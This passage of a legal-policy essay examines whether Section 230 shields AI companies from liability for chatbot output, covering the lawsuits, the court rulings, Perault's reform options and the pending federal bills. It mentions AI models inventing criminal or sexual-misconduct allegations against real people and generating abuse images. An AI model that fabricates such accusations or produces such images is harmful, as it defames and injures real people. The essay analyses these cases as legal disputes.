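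OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a San Francisco suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Raising a defense in an answer preserves it but does not ask the judge to rule on it, and no court appears to have ruled on this one yet. On 30 January the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to coordinate *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI from several counties.

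Seeborg, the judge in *Bouck*, is also hearing one of the related federal cases. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT and an alleged failure to warn of its risks. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that Seeborg refused in April to pause the suit while a state case about the mother's death went ahead. His decision concerned the overlap between the two cases, not immunity.

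OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack disputes the company's First Amendment defense.

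These cases may never test Perault's argument, even if a judge rules on Section 230. The families mostly allege that the companies designed a dangerous product and failed to warn people. A judge could decide that such claims do not treat the company as a publisher, and deny immunity on the second of the three statutory questions. Perault's prediction is about the third question, which is who provided the content.

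### Higher courts and pending cases

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI-written text, and no court appears to have granted immunity for a chatbot's answers. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a client advisory from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still called the status of generative AI features that transform or summarize content "an issue of first impression".

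The closest ruling in a company's favor that Crowell & Moring cite is *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024). The federal trial court in northern California held that X did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. X used the software to screen users' posts, which is very different from writing them.

The nearest appellate decision, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), went the other way. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. TikTok had not made the video, but its algorithm had selected it using data about her. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Suddeth*, where Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta's targeting of scam ads. Courts now disagree about whether Section 230 covers ranking and recommending, the uses that Perault thought might remain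 safe.

In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that companies cannot immediately appeal a court's refusal to grant them Section 230 immunity. Appellate rulings on Section 230 may therefore come slowly in the western states, where many technology companies are based.

A suit against Elon Musk's company xAI could raise the third question more directly. In a California federal court, three teenagers from Tennessee allege that its chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of Section 230. If xAI claims immunity, it can argue that users supplied the photographs and asked for the images. Meta made much the same argument about the scammers in *Bouck*, but Seeborg still treated what Meta's software had added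 as Meta's own.

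## The predicted costs of liability and the proposed laws

Perault accepts that liability would do some good. A company that faces lawsuits over its chatbot's answers has a reason to prevent harmful ones, and Perault expects engineers to design their products accordingly. His examples of harm include bomb-making instructions, help with cheating at school, racist language and disinformation. The argument is weak for some of these, because a company usually breaks no law when its software writes a student's essay or offensive text. The incentive works best for unlawful text, such as the invented conviction in the accountant example.

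Perault still thinks the current law is wrong for this technology. In an interview for Marketplace's *ChatGPT is a content host and creator* (2023), he said that legal risk would confine the technology to "narrow use cases" and that society would lose benefits nobody can yet foresee.

### The predicted costs

Perault predicts that without Section 230, people could sue an AI company under the laws of many states, and the company would have to pay lawyers even in cases it expected to win. Section 230 was meant to let an internet company offer the same search engine in Texas and New York, but an AI company might have to alter its chatbot for some states and withdraw it from others. The company might also keep the model out of certain products, restrict what the model can do, or allow only vetted users. A cautious company would block some lawful text along with the unlawful. Google and Microsoft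 could afford these costs more easily than a startup could, so fewer startups would enter the market.

The prediction that companies would offer different products in different states is the least convincing. Newspapers have no immunity for their own articles, yet they publish the same website in all fifty states. A chatbot carries more risk than a newspaper, since it writes far more than any editor could read, but that is a reason for a company to be careful everywhere, not to build a separate product for Texas. The prediction that companies would restrict lawful speech is more plausible, because a company may owe heavy damages for one defamatory answer but loses only a little of a user's goodwill when it refuses needlessly.

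### Who should bear the costs

John Bergmayer, who agrees with Perault that Section 230 does not cover chatbots, thinks the law should stay that way. Writing for Public Knowledge, he argues that companies should pay for the harms they cause, and that immunity would leave everyone else to pay while the companies kept the profits. With no broader law on AI in place, he considers lawsuits one of the few checks on reckless products. Perault warns that companies would deploy these models only where they could bear the potential costs, but Bergmayer replies that this would be good.

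He concedes that large companies can bear legal costs more easily than small ones. But he says a national restaurant chain can also better afford to defend a food-poisoning suit than a small restaurant can, and nobody concludes that small restaurants should therefore be less liable for making their customers ill.

The comparison is a good answer to the claim that startups deserve special protection from paying for real harm. It is less effective against Perault's other worry, the cost of defending suits that the company ought to win. Bergmayer is willing to reconsider if the benefits of these models become clear and "frivolous litigation costs" seem to be holding them back. He described ChatGPT in 2023 as mostly "a fun toy", which few people would say now, so his first condition has probably been met, but the second is much harder to establish.

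Jess Miers disagreed with Perault about the law in 2023 but shared his view of the costs of liability, and her Techdirt article quotes his warnings at length. She adds that independent developers were offering many products like ChatGPT and probably could not handle large numbers of lawsuits. She also thinks AI companies are unusually exposed to frivolous suits, because a user can coax a model into writing something unlawful and then sue over it.

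Perault expects liability to make companies build more safeguards, while she fears that losing Section 230 could discourage them from building any. Her fear made sense for the websites of the 1990s, when screening users' posts could turn a host into a publisher, but it makes less sense for a company that is already responsible for the text. OpenAI won the *Walters* defamation case partly because it had worked to reduce invented answers.

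### What has happened since 2023

Perault expected companies to narrow the "scope and scale" of deployment dramatically. OpenAI has not visibly done so. It began rolling out a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), which covers 13 complaints that plaintiffs filed against the company in two days that month.

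Two companies' decisions come closer to what he predicted. In October 2025 Character.AI, then fighting the *Garcia* suit over a teenager's death, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. A few days later Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Liability may have contributed to both decisions, but Character.AI was also facing questions from regulators, and Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. Companies restrict their models for other reasons too. Nover's *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI* describes companies that limited political or controversial output after public criticism.

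None of this shows how much effect liability has had, because there are no similar companies with immunity to compare. Perault's prediction could still be right if deployment, though wide, would have been wider without the risk of liability, and there is no record of the features that companies were too nervous to build. The period since 2023 also doesn't cleanly test how companies behave without immunity, because courts had hardly ruled on the question and companies could still hope to win. Perault recognized the difficulty and asked researchers to measure the harm from leaving the law unchanged. But the prediction isn't worth much if no amount of successful deployment could count against it, and at least the word "dramatically" looks wrong.

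Perault's prediction of suits in many states has come true. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but they filed separately. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

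Section 230 probably would not have stopped these suits, though, even if it covered chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, and those claims are the company's own statements. The states also object to its collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate count about its testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI faces roughly the litigation that Perault feared, but mostly not for the reason he gave.

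There is less evidence about startups. The speakers on *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast featuring Perault, argue that regulatory uncertainty already discourages companies from releasing open-source models and favors firms with more resources. Perault's employer, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the podcast and has a financial interest in that conclusion. Limited insurance could add to startups' disadvantage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that insurers are pulling back and puts the available coverage at $9 million to $50 million a policy. A startup may not survive a judgment above that limit, which a large company could pay.

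### *California v. Meta* and the value of the immunity

Perault wants AI companies to be able to end weak suits early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful for that purpose. Its ruling came in a case involving thousands of suits alleging that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and failed to protect young users. The trial judge let many of the claims proceed, and Meta appealed at once, arguing that an immunity is worthless if a company has to go through a trial before a higher court will enforce it.

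The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) rejects that argument. The judges held that Section 230 provides only a defense to liability, which is a right not to lose, so an appeals court can still protect it after a trial. Immunity from suit would be a right not to face trial at all, and an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. Meta pointed to the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought", but the judges read them as merely overriding inconsistent state laws. They added that Congress has expressly granted immunity from suit elsewhere, as in an antitrust exemption that spares defendants "the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

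In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Cope (2026) criticizes the decision for its effect on small websites. She points out that the same court wrote in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". She expects small services to remove lawful posts at the first legal threat if they must pay for years of litigation before Section 230 can help them. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, defends the usual rule of one appeal at the end of a case. It argues that companies could make cases longer and more expensive if they could appeal every ruling separately.

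A trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*, so EFF overstates the damage when it writes that anyone hosting other people's speech would first have to endure discovery or a trial. The decision matters when the trial judge denies the defense, because the company must then usually litigate to the end before it can appeal, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal, which the judge in this case had earlier refused to do. A mistaken denial could therefore ruin a startup.

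So simply extending Section 230 to chatbots would give AI companies less than Perault hoped for in 2023. If Congress wanted to spare them the cost of litigation, it would have to write "immune from suit" or something equally explicit into the statute.

### Perault's four options

Perault says an ideal reform would make AI companies bear costs in line with the social harm their products cause, and admits that this is "incredibly difficult to achieve". He then considers four ways to change the law.

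Congress could delete "in part" from Section 230's definition of an information content provider, so that the term covers only someone responsible "in whole" for creating or developing information. Perault expects this to immunize a company whose model writes something illegal in response to a prompt. He objects that it would also widen the immunity of every other technology company.

The wording may not have the effect he expects. Suppose a user asks whether the accountant has a criminal record, and the chatbot invents a conviction. If the company alone is responsible for the accusation, it is responsible "in whole" and still has no immunity. If the user shares the responsibility by having asked, nobody is responsible in whole, so the accusation has no provider. The company then has no immunity either, because immunity requires the information to come from another provider. The result is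 the same if the company, the user and the writers of the training text are all co-creators, as Bergmayer suggests they might be.

Read literally, the change could even harm ordinary websites. If two users write a post together, each is responsible only in part, so the site that hosts it could not attribute the post to another provider and might lose its immunity. A judge would probably try to avoid this perverse result, since Congress would obviously have meant to widen the immunity, but a company would be depending on the judge not to apply the text literally.

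Perault's second option keeps the current definition but adds that a large language model "shall not be considered an information content provider" when it answers another provider's query. This would not change the law for other websites, but he considers it too generous to AI companies, which he thinks should have some incentive to avoid illegal content.

The exemption has a similar drafting problem. It covers the model, but plaintiffs sue the company, which is the "person or entity" that the definition concerns. It also doesn't name anyone else as the provider of the answer, because a user who provides a question has not obviously provided the reply. The exemption is also limited to text, so it would not help xAI in the suit over Grok's images, and it would fit awkwardly with an agent that acts for hours on a single instruction. Congress could solve the first two problems by stating that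 the company is immune for whatever its model writes in reply to a user, but that law would be as broad as Perault feared.

**Adding other reforms.** Either change might attract more votes if it were combined with other reforms. Democrats might accept it if Section 230 no longer applied to cases under state civil rights law, and Republicans might accept it if platforms faced more liability for removing conservative speech. Perault notes that experts expect such additions to increase censorship in some cases and harmful content in others. The additions would also weaken ordinary websites' protection in exchange for an immunity that benefits AI companies.

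Perault would prefer to leave Section 230 alone and pass a separate, temporary law giving language models a narrow immunity. The immunity would expire after two years and have exceptions for cases such as a model's active involvement in federal crimes. The law would also protect both companies and researchers when companies share data with researchers under proper privacy and security measures. Government-funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community organizations would study questions such as whether the models disproportionately harm marginalized groups, and could recommend a permanent law at the end of the two years. Perault described the idea to Marketplace as a "policy experiment".

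This proposal is the most attractive of the four, because it could explicitly grant immunity from suit and would end automatically if Congress did nothing. But Perault calls the immunity narrow without saying which claims it would block. His only specific exception, for federal criminal law, narrows it little, since Section 230 has always had the same exception. If the immunity blocked defamation and wrongful death claims, the people harmed during the experiment would bear the losses themselves.

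Because of the sunset clause, Congress would also have to decide whether the immunity covers everything written during the two years or only suits filed during them. Suppose the chatbot invents the accountant's conviction a month before the law expires. Under the first rule, the accountant can never sue the company. Under the second, the accountant can wait a month and then sue, so a sensible company would behave as if it had no immunity. Only the first rule gives companies the freedom to experiment that Perault wants.

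Two years may also have been too short. If Congress had passed the law in the spring of 2023, it would have expired in the spring of 2025, around the time of the first important rulings in *Walters* and *Garcia*. And because the experiment would have immunized every company at once, there would have been no comparison group, so the audit committees could not easily have separated the effects of immunity from the effects of rapidly improving models.

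### What Congress and the White House did

Perault expected Congress to hold hearings and introduce bills designed to produce headlines, but not to adopt his proposals or any other new rules while the courts decided. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the opposite of what he had recommended, a bill to deny Section 230 immunity in claims involving generative AI. *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* (Bailey, 2023) argued that the senators would not have proposed the bill unless they thought Section 230 already protected AI companies, but legislators also write bills to settle doubtful points. The bill never became law. By early 2025 Congress had considered 158 bills mentioning AI in two years and passed no comprehensive AI law, according to a Brennan Center count reported in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025).

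The White House took a position closer to Perault's on 20 March 2026. In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, it asked Congress to override many state AI laws and recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, observes that such a rule would protect AI companies without settling whether Section 230 does. She also doubts that courts could cleanly separate a user's misconduct from a flaw in the product, since both shape what a chatbot writes.

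The framework would protect companies in different cases from the ones Perault had in mind. If a user innocently asks about the accountant and gets a false answer, the company would not be protected, because no third party has used the model unlawfully. The company might get some protection in a case like *Bouck*, where scammers used Meta's tools to commit fraud. The framework would also let states keep enforcing their consumer protection laws, which the attorneys general are using against OpenAI.

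Congress has since produced several draft bills. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one that would override some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Like Perault's plan, it has a time limit, but it concerns state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

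Other politicians want more liability. In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley wrote in a September post that AI companies should be "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*). *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn warns that this could reduce open-source development, much as Perault warned about ordinary liability.

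Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. So Perault's forecast was right about legislation, although lawmakers have been more active than "stand still" suggests.

### Perault's later views

Perault now argues mainly about whom the law should target. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. He writes that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not dictate how hammers are made. He wants governments to enforce existing laws against people who misuse AI, and he does not mention the temporary immunity he proposed in 2023. The hammer comparison suits a scammer who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent ads, but not a case where a chatbot invents someone's criminal conviction, because the user did nothing wrong and the tool itself produced the harm.

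*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which a16z published unsigned, goes further. It rejects immunity for wrongdoers but proposes a presumption that users, not developers, are liable for "prompted outputs". A plaintiff could overcome the presumption where the developer is clearly responsible, for example because it intentionally designed a product to do wrong. The firm expects this to let developers win many cases on a motion to dismiss, and it suggests caps on damages. Under such a rule the accountant might recover nothing, because the user is blameless and the developer never intended the falsehood.

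Another of the firm's proposals improves on Perault's experiment. It would give developers who join a supervised trial "temporary and conditional relief from specific liability rules". Researchers could then compare these developers with those still under the ordinary rules, although companies that volunteer may differ from those that do not.
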